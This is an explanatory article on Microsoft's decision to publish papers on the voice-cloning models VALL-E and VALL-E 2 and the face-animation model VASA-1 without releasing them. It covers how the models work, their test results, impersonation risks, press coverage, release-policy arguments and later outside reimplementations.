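# Microsoft's withholding of the VALL-E and VASA-1 generative models

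## VALL-E in 2023: a voice-cloning paper published without the model

Microsoft researchers built VALL-E and VASA-1, two generative models that imitate real people. VALL-E, described in a January 2023 paper, reads text aloud in a person's voice using only a three-second recording of it. VASA-1, described in April 2024, turns one photograph and a sound clip into a video of a talking face. Microsoft published the papers and some samples, but not the models.

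The worry with models like these is impersonation. Someone who can clone a voice can make a deepfake, a recording in which a real person seems to say things they never said, or phone a bank in a customer's voice. A news story from the time, AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*, reported that scammers had used an AI speech tool in January 2020 to steal $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. Some banks check customers' identity by voice, and GZERO Media's *that robot sounds just like you* lists getting past those checks among the likely abuses.

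### What a laboratory can release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. It uses a six-level scale from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service, downloadable, and fully open. For voice cloning, most of the argument is about three of these levels.

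"Withholding" here means the most cautious option, which is to publish a paper and samples without releasing the code or the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or giving the public access to the model. Outsiders can read how the model works and listen to clips the laboratory picked, but they cannot run it.

The next option is restricted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it through a service, under conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this arrangement, which is that the developer can enforce rules on use, monitor what customers do and cut them off. OpenAI restricted access to Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of audio. According to GZERO Media, OpenAI tested it with a group of clients, who had to get consent from anyone they imitated and disclose that the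 voices were AI-generated.

In an open release, the developer puts code or weights online for anyone to download. A fully open release includes everything, even the training data, while a downloadable one usually includes the weights and the architecture. The difference hardly matters for impersonation, since the weights are enough to run the model and nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

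Withholding a model also has drawbacks, because other scientists cannot check the results and people who build detectors cannot generate test material. Solaiman describes a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks, and found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed. VALL-E fits that pattern, though the paper revealed a good deal about how to build such a model.

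### How VALL-E copies a voice

Zero-shot text-to-speech is the reading of text in a voice that was absent from the model's training data, using only a short sample of that voice. Earlier systems mostly turned text into phonemes (units of pronunciation), phonemes into a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time), and the spectrogram into audio. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, replaced the spectrogram with a string of discrete codes. They could then treat speech as a language model treats text, as a sequence in which each item can be predicted from the ones before it.

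The codes come from EnCodec, an existing neural audio codec, which compresses sound and rebuilds it. EnCodec converts 24,000 audio values a second into 75 frames a second, a 320-fold reduction. It describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from its own codebook of 1,024 entries. EnCodec picks the entry in the first codebook that is closest to the sound, then uses the second codebook to describe what the first choice missed, and so on through the eighth. The first code therefore carries the most information, including much of what makes a speaker recognisable, and the later ones add fine detail.

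A three-second sample therefore becomes 225 frames of eight codes, or 1,800 codes. Each code takes ten bits, so VALL-E receives only a little over two kilobytes of data about the speaker's voice.

Two models then do the work. The first produces only the first code of each frame, one frame after another. Write $x$ for the phonemes, $\tilde{c}_{:,1}$ for the first codes of the voice sample, and $c_{t,1}$ for the first code of frame $t$ in the new speech. The model's formula is

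$$p(c_{:,1}\mid x,\tilde{c}_{:,1})=\prod_{t=0}^{T}p(c_{t,1}\mid c_{<t,1},\tilde{c}_{:,1},x)$$

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its codes, each conditional on the text, the voice sample and all the earlier codes. To generate speech, the program draws the next code from its conditional distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

VALL-E can clone a voice without being trained on it because of how the researchers set up the input. They put the transcript of the voice sample before the text they want spoken, and the sample's codes at the start of the audio sequence. The model then continues the sequence as it would a partial recording, and the most likely continuation is the same person speaking the next sentence.

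The second model fills in codes two to eight. It handles one codebook at a time but all frames at once, so it runs seven times however long the speech is. It uses the phonemes, the codes from the earlier codebooks and all eight rows of codes from the voice sample. The work is split between two models because people talk at different speeds. The first model has to go frame by frame until the sentence is finished, but the number of frames is then fixed, so the second can process them in parallel. EnCodec's decoder then turns the full grid of codes into sound.

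### Training and tests

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on LibriLight, about 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by roughly 7,000 speakers. They report that earlier systems used at most 600 hours, usually of clean studio speech. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of labelled speech and used it to produce transcripts, which contained errors. The two VALL-E models have 12 layers each, and the team trained them for 800,000 steps on 16 Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

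Training VALL-E did not take much hardware. The audiobook recordings used for training were public, EnCodec already existed, and the paper lists the layer sizes, batch size and learning rate. Microsoft withheld the finished model more than the knowledge of how to build it, and outside programmers later wrote unofficial versions.

The researchers ran the main test on LibriSpeech, another audiobook collection, whose test speakers do not appear in the training data. They used 2.2 hours of clips, each between 4 and 10 seconds long. For each clip, they cut a three-second sample from a different recording of the same speaker and had VALL-E read the clip's text in that voice. They used a speech recogniser to transcribe the output and measure the word error rate, and a speaker verification model to score how alike the voices were, from −1 to 1. Six native speakers also rated similarity from 1 to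 5 on one clip for each of 40 speakers. The researchers compared VALL-E with YourTTS, the strongest zero-shot system at the time.

| | Similarity, rated by listeners | Word error rate | Similarity, scored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.754 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 5.9% | 0.580 |
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 7.7% | 0.337 |

Listeners rated VALL-E's copies almost as similar to the speaker as the speaker's own recordings, and the margins of error (0.10 either way) overlap. But the panel had only six raters, and the automatic score still shows a clear gap between the copies and the real recordings. The automatic score is also more relevant to the bank scenario, because voice checks use the same general kind of software. It is an average, though, and the team did not report how often a cloned voice would have passed as the real customer.

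Results were weaker on VCTK, a dataset whose speakers have a wider range of accents. Listeners there gave VALL-E 3.81 for similarity, against 3.70 for YourTTS and 4.29 for real speech. YourTTS had an advantage because it had trained on most of those speakers. Headlines correctly reported that VALL-E could work from a three-second sample, but it did better with more audio. Its automatic similarity score rose from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten. Wang and colleagues admitted that some words came out unclear, doubled or missing, and that the training data was mostly people reading aloud.

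In a further experiment, the researchers removed the voice sample from the first model's input but kept it for the second. The speech was just as intelligible, with the word error rate still at 5.9%, but its automatic similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236. (The table gives 0.580 for the same system as the 0.585; the paper has both figures.) The speaker's identity therefore comes from the clip, and the weights supply a general ability to continue any voice. This matters for release because anyone with the weights could have applied them to whatever recordings they could find, without a studio session or the target's cooperation.

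In the samples, VALL-E copies the clip's echo and the speaker's emotion as well as the voice. If the speaker sounds angry, for example, the new sentence does too. The evidence for both abilities is a set of clips on the demo page, without scores, but either would make a fake phone call more convincing.

The VALL-E team could test YourTTS because its developers had released the weights. They could not run the same similarity test on AudioLM, Google's speech model, because it was not open, so that cell in their results is blank. Because Microsoft withheld VALL-E, anyone who later wanted to compare a new system with it had the same problem.

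### What Microsoft said about the risk

Wang and colleagues discussed misuse in three sentences at the end of the paper, under the heading "Broader impacts". They first named two dangers, "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". They then wrote that "it is possible to build a detection model" that could tell whether VALL-E had produced a clip, but did not say that they had built one. Finally, they promised to apply Microsoft's AI Principles in further development. They did not announce anywhere in the paper that Microsoft was withholding the model, or explain why.

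If anything, the paper's first page suggested that the model would be released. It gives the address of unilm, a public code repository where the same group posts its work. Microsoft listed VALL-E there in January 2023 with a link to the demos. Many other entries on the list carry the tag "[Model Release]", but VALL-E's does not. It still had no such tag in March 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the list. For comparison, the group announced BEiT-3, a model for images and text, without weights in August 2022 and posted them the following March.

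There is only thin evidence on whether caution explains VALL-E's missing code. *Microsoft Papers with no code/data release*, a list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, records that VALL-E's folder in the repository was empty. So were four others in the same repository, for a model that reads documents, an image-training method, an image-and-text model and a translation system, none of which can imitate anyone's voice. Some of Microsoft's researchers seem to have just made folders and never filled them. However, the group did release the weights of WavLM, a model that analyses speech instead of producing it, which at least fits the idea that they treated voice cloning differently.

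The ethics statement on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page goes further than the paper, repeating the two dangers and adding a consent condition. According to the statement, the researchers ran their experiments "under the assumption that the user agrees to be the target speaker". If the model is ever applied to new speakers in the real world, it should come with a detector and a protocol to make sure that the speaker approves. Microsoft put this text on the family page later, but the consent condition was public within weeks of the paper, since Curry (2023), in *Microsoft Previews Audio Cloning AI System*, quoted nearly identical wording on 31 January 2023.

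This goes further than the paper, which said only that a detector was "possible". Now there should be a detector, and the speaker's approval is required. But the assumption about consent treats the user and the target as one person, so it does not cover impersonation, where the target is someone else who knows nothing about it. It does not describe the experiments very well either, since the test voices came from existing speech datasets and the paper does not mention asking those readers for approval. As Curry pointed out, nobody knew how the protocol would work in practice.

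The statement also stops short of announcing a decision. It sets conditions for a future release without saying whether there will be one.

### How the press filled the gap

Reporters speculated about the missing reason for withholding VALL-E. AI Business noted that Microsoft had released no code and guessed that this "could be because" VALL-E can reproduce a speaker's identity. Curry wrote that Microsoft had not confirmed whether it planned to make VALL-E public, and took the lack of a release as some assurance that the company understood the risks.

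Other coverage omitted the hedge. In *New Microsoft AI Can Clone Your Voice From Three Seconds of Audio*, Harrison Dupré wrote for Futurism that Microsoft itself had said it was not opening the code because of "potential risks in misuse of the model". The paper uses those words to describe what could go wrong with VALL-E, in a sentence unrelated to the code. Dupré also wrote that Microsoft was working on a detector, though the researchers had said only that one was possible.

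The guess may well be right. The team named impersonation as a danger and said a real-world version should have consent checks, so it had an obvious reason not to post the weights. But Microsoft also had a commercial reason, since it was already selling synthetic voices, and the other empty folders suggest that neglect can produce the same result. The evidence from 2023 shows little more than that concern about impersonation could have been the reason.

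In May 2023, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum which subscription she needed to use VALL-E (Barton, 2023, *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*). A Microsoft moderator answered that VALL-E was a research project, "not available for any form of public consumption at this time", and that there was no waiting list. The moderator suggested Custom Neural Voice instead, which customers have to apply for under what Microsoft calls Limited Access. The reply did not mention impersonation or any other risk. It was not until VALL-E 2, in 2024, that Microsoft wrote on the model's own page that it had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access.

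## VASA-1 and VALL-E 2 in 2024: Microsoft says it will not release them

In April 2024 Microsoft announced VASA-1, its model for generating talking faces, and this time said explicitly that it would not release the model. Two months later it announced VALL-E 2, an improved version of its voice-cloning model, and made a similar statement.

### How VASA-1 animates a photograph

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *VASA-1* that earlier talking-face systems produced rigid-looking faces because they concentrated on matching the lips to the sound. Their model generates lip movement, expression, gaze, blinking and head movement together.

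The program first uses encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers) to split the photograph into four parts. A three-dimensional block of features, $V^{app}$, holds the appearance of the face. Three codes hold the person's identity ($z^{id}$), how the head is turned ($z^{pose}$), and everything the face is doing at that moment ($z^{dyn}$). A decoder turns these parts back into a picture.

The hard part is keeping the four separate. If some of a person's identity leaked into the movement code, moving that code to another photograph would change the face. The researchers dealt with this by swapping codes during training. They took two frames, $i$ and $j$, from the same video, redrew frame $j$ with the head pose of frame $i$, and redrew frame $i$ with the facial movement of frame $j$:

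$$\mathcal{D}(V_j^{app},z_j^{id},z_i^{pose},z_j^{dyn})\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{D}(V_i^{app},z_i^{id},z_i^{pose},z_j^{dyn})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. Both pictures should show the same person with the same pose and expression, so training reduces any difference between them. The researchers also applied one person's movements to another person's face and penalised the networks if face-recognition features showed that the identity had changed.

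A diffusion transformer then supplies the movement. Diffusion models learn to recover data from noise, so they can start from pure noise and end up with something new that resembles the training data. The data here are sequences of pose and movement codes from real videos. The researchers add noise to a sequence $X^0$ to get $X^t$, where $t$ is the noise step, and train the network $\mathcal{H}$ to recover the original by minimising

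$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^0-\mathcal{H}(X^t,t,C)\rVert^2$$

$C$ stands for the conditions, mainly features that an existing speech model, Wav2Vec2, extracts from the audio. A user can also set the gaze direction, the distance from the camera and a slight shift in emotion. The program processes the audio in windows and carries the last few frames of each window into the next, so that the joins are smooth.

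During training the researchers randomly left conditions out, so the network can also predict movement without the audio. When generating a video, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference. For the audio alone, the rule is

$$\hat{X}^0=(1+\lambda)\,\mathcal{H}(\text{with audio})-\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\text{without audio})$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the mouth follow the sound more strictly.

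Finally, the decoder combines the pose and movement codes for each frame with the appearance and identity from the photograph. The movement codes are not specific to any person, so VASA-1 needs only one photograph, much as VALL-E needed only three seconds of speech. VASA-1 also works with paintings, singing and non-English speech, although its training data contained none of these.

### Speed, cost and tests

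VASA-1 generates 512 × 512 pixel video at up to 40 frames a second, with a delay of 170 milliseconds, on a desktop computer with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. That is fast enough for a live video call, so an impersonator with the model's weights could answer questions in real time, but would still need a way to fake the voice.

Training also took little compute. The encoders and decoder, with about 200 million parameters, took around seven days to train on four Nvidia A6000 cards, and the diffusion transformer, with only about 29 million, took about three more days. Xu and colleagues trained on roughly 500,000 clips. Some came from VoxCeleb2, a public collection of talking-face videos with about 6,000 people, and the rest from a high-resolution set of about 3,500 people that the team collected itself. An outside laboratory could afford the hardware but would have to find a substitute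 for the team's own set.

The main comparison used 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly from coaching sessions and lectures. The researchers measured the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones. They also used existing software to score how well the lips matched the sound, and measured how far the head turned between frames.

| | Video distance (lower is better) | Lip-sync confidence (higher is better) | Head movement |
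|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 304.83 | −0.12 | 0.190 |
| SadTalker | 214.51 | 5.50 | 0.252 |
| Audio2Head | 209.77 | 5.99 | 0.239 |
| VASA-1 | 105.88 | 7.96 | 0.316 |
| Real video | 29.25 | 7.19 | 0.405 |

VASA-1 halved the video distance of the best earlier system in the test, but its distance was still more than three times that of real video. Its heads also moved less than real ones. Its lip-sync score was better than that of real video because of the exaggeration step. With $\lambda$ at zero, the score drops to about 7.1, slightly below real video. A higher score than real video therefore doesn't prove that the output looks real, and the first version of the paper includes no test in which people tried to tell generated video from real video.

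### The refusal and its conditions

On the project page, the researchers say that they are working on virtual characters and are not impersonating anyone real. This fairly describes the demonstrations, in which every face except the Mona Lisa's belongs to a computer-generated person. But nothing in VASA-1's design would stop it from animating a photograph of a real person, such as a politician. Xu and colleagues define the task as animating a single picture of an arbitrary person, and they trained the model on videos of real people.

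The researchers admit that someone could misuse VASA-1 to impersonate people. They offer the reassurance that its videos still contain identifiable artifacts and score below real video in tests. Both points were true in April 2024, but neither could be expected to last, because this kind of research aims to remove artifacts and match real video.

The researchers say that, despite the risk, VASA-1 could make access to education fairer, help people who have trouble communicating, and offer companionship or therapeutic support. These benefits are plausible, and the paper cites earlier work on avatars in teaching and therapy. However, the experiments in the paper's first version test only the quality and control of the video, and none involved pupils or patients using VASA-1.

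The VASA-1 researchers said they had no plans to release a demo, an API (a way for other programs to use the model), a product, further implementation details or anything related until they were "certain that the technology will be used responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations". The Stack, a technology news site, dated the statement to 15 April 2024.

This refusal is much clearer than anything Microsoft wrote about VALL-E in 2023. It follows directly from the discussion of misuse and benefits, which makes the reason clear. Microsoft ruled out restricted access as well as an open release.

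This only postpones a release, though, and the conditions are unclear. Taken literally, "certain" is an impossible standard, because no company can be certain how its customers will use a face generator. "Proper regulations" could mean existing laws or future ones, and the researchers did not name a law or a country. They also did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or how. "We" presumably means the research team, but research teams do not usually decide what Microsoft sells.

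The closest description of how Microsoft might approve a release of VASA-1 is in Liu's post about the other model, *VALL-E 2*. Liu cites six Responsible AI Principles that Microsoft introduced in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and adds that a company standard and a governance framework are meant to bring them into each team's daily work. Liu describes this general process but does not name a person or committee with the power to approve a release, or a check that a model like VASA-1 would have to pass.

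VALL-E's consent condition was easier to verify, because a service either gets the speaker's approval or does not. Outsiders had no comparable test for VASA-1, so they had little to judge Microsoft by when it later turned the model into a product.

Research on VASA-1 continued, and NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, accepted Xu and colleagues' paper for a talk. The later version of the paper includes the model sizes and training times given above, which are missing from the first version, so Microsoft did release some of the "additional implementation details" it had said it did not plan to release. *VASA-3D* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used VASA-1's movement codes to animate a three-dimensional head made from one portrait. Anyone outside Microsoft would have had to rebuild VASA-1 to try this.

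### A detector with 97.8% accuracy

In the first version of the VASA-1 paper, the researchers said only that they were "interested in" using their technique to improve forgery detection. By the later version, they had trained a neural network to tell VASA-1's videos from real ones, and reported 97.8% accuracy. They were also training general detectors for faked faces on data that included VASA-1's videos. They reported an "obvious improvement" in how well those detectors generalised in early results, but gave no figures.

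The 97.8% sounds better than it is, because most videos are real. Suppose that a website checks 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fakes made with VASA-1, and that the detector errs equally often on real and fake ones. It catches about 98 of the fakes. But it also wrongly flags 2.2% of the 99,900 real videos, which is about 2,198 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{97.8}{97.8+2{,}197.8}\approx 4.3\%$$

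About 23 out of every 24 flagged videos would be genuine. A platform could not delete videos on that basis, but it could use the detector to choose which ones a person should look at. If half of the videos were fake, 97.8% of those flagged by the same detector would be fake.

The equal error rates are an assumption. Xu and colleagues did not describe the test set or say how the mistakes divided between real and fake videos. If half of the test videos were fake, and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real videos while catching 95.7% of fakes, its overall accuracy would still be 97.8%. But on the website's 100,000 videos, it would raise only about 100 false alarms and catch about 96 fakes, so nearly half of its alarms would be right. The published accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether the detector would be much use to a website.

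The reported accuracy also applies only to VASA-1's own output. While Microsoft kept the model to itself, hardly any such videos were in circulation, and most fakes on a platform would have come from other programs. The general detectors are therefore the more useful project. Microsoft was well placed to build them, since only it could generate the test material.

### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

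VALL-E sometimes garbled or doubled words because it drew each audio code at random from all the possible ones, and even a very unlikely code comes up eventually. It made 75 draws for each second of speech, so if each draw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a bad code, a ten-second sentence would have a 53% chance of containing at least one.

The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, in which the program draws only from the most probable codes, up to a set total probability. This avoids most errors, but the model can get stuck repeating a code, often one for silence. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines nucleus sampling with drawing from the full range of codes, under the name repetition-aware sampling. The program draws a code by nucleus sampling, and if that code occurred more than once in the last ten steps, it discards the code and draws again from the full range.

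The other change lets VALL-E 2 process neighbouring codes in groups of two, four or eight instead of one at a time, which shortens the sequence and speeds up generation. Groups of two worked about as well as single codes. With groups of eight, the word error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.2% and the voice became less like the speaker's.

Chen and colleagues wrote that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". By this they meant that it scored better than real recordings on three measures: word error rate, and listeners' ratings of naturalness and of similarity to the speaker. They added that the conclusion rested solely on LibriSpeech and VCTK, the two collections of read speech that the VALL-E team had also used. Twenty native speakers of American English did the rating, with one test sentence for each of 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. These are the results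 for the version without grouping:

| | Similarity: real / VALL-E 2 | Naturalness compared with real speech (−3 to 3) | Word error rate: real / VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 / 4.61 | +0.03 | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 / 4.42 | +0.21 | 0.3% / 0.9% |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 / 4.28 | +0.08 | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 / 3.95 | +0.12 | 0.3% / 3.3% |

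On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 beat real speech on all three measures, though two of the margins were tiny. On VCTK, it did not meet the paper's definition of human parity. Its similarity rating was slightly below that of real speech with a three-second sample and far below it with a ten-second sample. The version that works in pairs tied with real speech at 4.47 with a three-second sample, but did worse with longer ones. The word error rate was also higher than for real speech, although it fell to zero with a three-second sample when the program made five attempts and kept the best.

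VALL-E 2 probably beat real speech on the LibriSpeech similarity rating because people sound a little different from one recording to the next, while the model copies the sample closely. The original VALL-E, which Chen and colleagues retrained for the comparison, also beat real speech, with a rating of 4.45. Speaker-verification software still scored real recordings clearly higher, at 0.779 against 0.643 for VALL-E 2, but the definition of parity does not include that score.

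"Human parity" was therefore a claim about short sentences read aloud, and only half of the evidence supports it. For impersonation, the drop in garbled words may matter more, because someone making a fake phone call doesn't need a perfect score from listeners, but a garbled word could expose him. On LibriSpeech, the retrained VALL-E had a word error rate of 3.1% on a single attempt, about twice that of VALL-E 2.

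### "No plans", and the headlines

In the introduction to the VALL-E 2 paper, and in the same text on the project page, Microsoft calls the model "purely a research project" and says it has "no plans" to turn it into a product or widen public access. The text then lists many possible uses, including education, translation and chatbots. It ends by repeating the two dangers from the 2023 paper and the requirements for a detector and the speaker's approval.

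Unlike the VASA-1 researchers, Chen and colleagues did not say that the danger was their reason for withholding the model. That is a reasonable guess, since they mentioned both in the same paragraph, but they also gave no condition under which their plans would change. They showed little progress on detection, repeating the line from 2023 that it "is possible" to build a detector, again without saying that they had built one. They did add a web address for reporting abuse of VALL-E 2, although the public cannot use the model.

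Headlines about VALL-E 2 gave a reason for withholding it that Microsoft had not stated. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* went on to call the model "too dangerous to release, scientists say". The Decoder said Microsoft was "afraid to release it". Neither phrase appears in the VALL-E 2 paper, on its project page or in Liu's post, and the statements that Live Science quoted do not contain the words "too dangerous". Microsoft's statements on VASA-1 do not contain those words either, though the Live Science headline would have been a fairer summary of them. "Too dangerous" suggests that somebody had assessed the danger and found it too great. Microsoft named risks but did not publish such an assessment for either model.

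In July 2026 the VALL-E 2 project page still said that there were no plans to expand access, although gentic.news' *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2* (2026), dated 30 March 2026, had reported that Microsoft had put the code and weights on GitHub. The site labels that article as AI-generated, and the article does not link to any repository. It also says the model was trained on 60,000 hours of LibriLight, but Chen and colleagues used Libriheavy, a 50,000-hour labelled version of LibriLight. Microsoft did open-source a different speech model in August 2025, which its *VibeVoice* (2025) describes.

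## How others responded, and the similar systems they built

Outsiders could not test VALL-E or VASA-1 themselves and had to judge them by the papers and samples. TechNewsWorld's *Microsoft’s New AI Can Simulate Anyone’s Voice From a 3-Second Sample* quotes Mark Vena, an analyst at SmartTech Research, who found it "difficult to believe" that VALL-E could copy a speaker's emotion from a few seconds of audio. Giacomo Miceli, a computer scientist who had built a website of endless synthetic conversation, was impressed by the same ability, though he expected longer clips to sound slightly off.

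Krohn, in *VALL-E*, thought the sound quality was nothing new, since Google's Duplex had shown human-level speech five years earlier. He thought the real change was that VALL-E needed only three seconds of someone's voice. Listening tests by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft fit this view. VALL-E beat YourTTS by 0.93 points on similarity to the speaker but only 0.12 on naturalness, although the two scales differ.

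PC Gamer's *Microsoft's VASA-1 takes AI-generated video one step closer* noted that the researchers had clearly picked their best clips and that a video of VASA-1 running in real time looked much less convincing. The writer was more worried that VASA-1 ran on a desktop PC.

Opinions on the withholding itself were less favorable. TechSpot complained that keeping VASA-1 private was the team's only tangible effort to prevent abuse. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* repeated a comparison to inventing dynamite and then warning that it could blow things up. It also quoted Kevin Surace, chair of the authentication firm Token, who said Microsoft had held back "for now" and that open-source development would make regulation impossible anyway.

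### What withholding prevents

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning as its main example and identifies three hazards of publishing research. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm with little skill. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people with some technical ability cause harm. An attention hazard is publicity that gives a wrongdoer the idea.

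By withholding the models, Microsoft avoided the product hazard and part of the data hazard. But the papers still explained the methods, and the samples still drew attention to them.

There is still a decent case for withholding the models. A scammer who has read about VALL-E has to find someone who can build it, collect speech to train it on, and fit the result into an existing phone scam. Many would give up or never start. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expressions in a video. Its developers kept the code private, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product.

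Withholding a model is also reversible, whereas *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the open release of weights "irreversible". The paper discusses Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights leaked soon after Meta let researchers download them in 2023 under a non-commercial licence. Microsoft would have risked a similar leak by giving VALL-E's weights to selected laboratories.

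The third argument is that delay gives other people time to prepare, which helps only if someone uses that time. Microsoft trained a detector for VASA-1's videos but reported none for VALL-E. Lawmakers also had work to do. Michael Teich, an intellectual property lawyer, told TechNewsWorld that existing laws on fraud, defamation and elections covered some abuses of voice cloning, but that few laws dealt with the technology itself.

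### How much a release would have added

The harm from releasing a model depends on what people can already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the extra harm "marginal risk". They ask anyone assessing a release to identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then gives evidence of the marginal risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions.

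Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Ovadya and Whittlestone's. Ovadya and Whittlestone clearly identified voice-cloning scams as a threat, but barely compared open models with closed ones or with other technology. Kapoor and colleagues say that a study with such a gap cannot show on its own that open models increase the danger, though the gap does not make the study wrong.

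Nobody seems to have done the full analysis for VALL-E, but a rough version is possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that criminals were already using synthetic voices for financial crimes by 2019. In January 2023 anyone could download YourTTS, though its copies sounded less like the original speaker than VALL-E's did. Commercial services could also clone voices, although The Decoder reported in 2024 that software like ElevenLabs needed longer recordings than VALL-E 2.

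An open release would therefore have let people imitate voices more closely and from less audio, with nobody monitoring the use. Needing less audio helps little in imitating a politician, who has hours of speech online, but it helps much more when the target is a private person and the scammer has only a voicemail greeting. Nobody knows how many more scams would have followed.

The added risk has probably shrunk since then, because a scammer in 2026 would have little reason to choose the original VALL-E over newer models. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) compares Voxtral, a newer voice-cloning model, with two from ElevenLabs on a standard test. All three had word error rates of about 1%, and Voxtral scored 0.628 for speaker similarity, against 0.392 and 0.413 for the ElevenLabs models. The original VALL-E made several times as many word errors, though on a different test.

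Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of refusing.

### Objections to withholding

One drawback of withholding the models is that outside scientists and detector builders can't work with them. *VALL-E Revisited* (2024), a replication study, gives the lack of open code as a reason for doing the work. Microsoft could have solved much of this problem by letting vetted researchers use the models on its own servers, without exposing the weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone list access on request as an option, and suggest funding a proper vetting system so that individual researchers don't have to look applicants up on Google.

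Withholding the models also delays useful applications. The delay matters less than it seems for audiobooks and chatbots, because a company can hire a speaker and record as much as it needs. It matters much more for someone who has lost their speech and has only a few short recordings of their old voice. A service with identity checks could help that person without an open release.

A company that announces a model but declines to release it also gains publicity, with credit for both its skill and its restraint. Biometric Update remarked that Microsoft was surely not announcing VASA-1 to apologise. Headlines calling VALL-E 2 "too dangerous" also made it sound more formidable. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned that restricting research could cause public confusion or panic in this way.

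The best reply is that publicity also warns defenders. Ovadya and Whittlestone say some public concern may be necessary before telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number. But a warning is more useful when it tells people what to do. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it urged banks to phase out voice authentication, according to GZERO Media. The VALL-E paper also warned that synthetic speech could fool voice authentication, but it gave banks no advice.

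Digital Trends' *The new AI tool that was deemed ‘too dangerous’ to release* compared the VALL-E 2 announcement with OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. The comparison is only partly right, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as four sizes between February and November of that year. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that period. Microsoft set no stages for releasing VALL-E 2 and no date for reviewing its decision. It could have promised to reconsider every few months, or once someone else had reproduced the model, both options on Ovadya and Whittlestone's list.

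Some critics would have liked Microsoft to publish less. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) finds it "astounding" that researchers published big advances in fake video so unquestioningly, even though many of them kept their code private. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related point about VALL-E 2 in *Import AI 377*. He argues that sometimes "just showing that something can be done" spreads a technology, and he expected someone to use this kind of voice cloning soon despite Microsoft's refusal to release the model.

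### The unofficial versions of VALL-E

The first attempt came within days, when a programmer with the username enhuiz made the first commit to *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* (2023) on 11 January 2023. It used EnCodec, as Microsoft's model did, but was called a "toy" in the next day's instructions. According to a later version, the example had memorised a single sentence and was "not usable", and a trained model was yet to come.

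Others copied VALL-E's method but not its trained weights, so anyone starting from the paper still had to train a model on a large amount of speech.

Another programmer, Feiteng Li, wrote a version of VALL-E that people could train on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Like Microsoft, Li did not provide a well-trained model; SourcePulse's *vall-e by lifeiteng* says this was to avoid abuse.

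A single programmer, called Plachtaa, rebuilt VALL-E X, a related model that Microsoft had also withheld, and put trained weights online for anyone to use. Plachtaa explains in *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X* that the model can make a person speak a language they don't know. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 29 July 2023, less than seven months after the original VALL-E paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this situation the defector problem, in which restraint by most developers achieves little if one of them goes ahead anyway.

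These early copies were probably much worse than Microsoft's model. *Amphion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that open versions had typically been trained on hundreds of hours of speech, compared with 60,000 for Microsoft's. Amphion is a free toolkit for generating speech and music. Its developers, a different group from the VALL-E team, trained their own VALL-E on 45,000 hours and released it. They tested it by giving it the first three seconds of a real recording and having it continue.

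| | Length of test clips | Similarity, scored automatically | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's VALL-E | 4–10 seconds | 0.51 | 3.8% |
| Amphion's VALL-E | 10–20 seconds | 0.51 | 3.4% |

The scores are almost the same, but they come from different clips, and the Amphion team had to take Microsoft's figures from the paper. The team also reported no listening test for its VALL-E. The results still suggest that an outside group with enough data could get close to the original. They date from around September 2024, about 20 months after Microsoft's paper.

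Other copies lagged behind. The developer of *vall-e*, another unofficial version, offers weights with a warning that they "aren't up to par".

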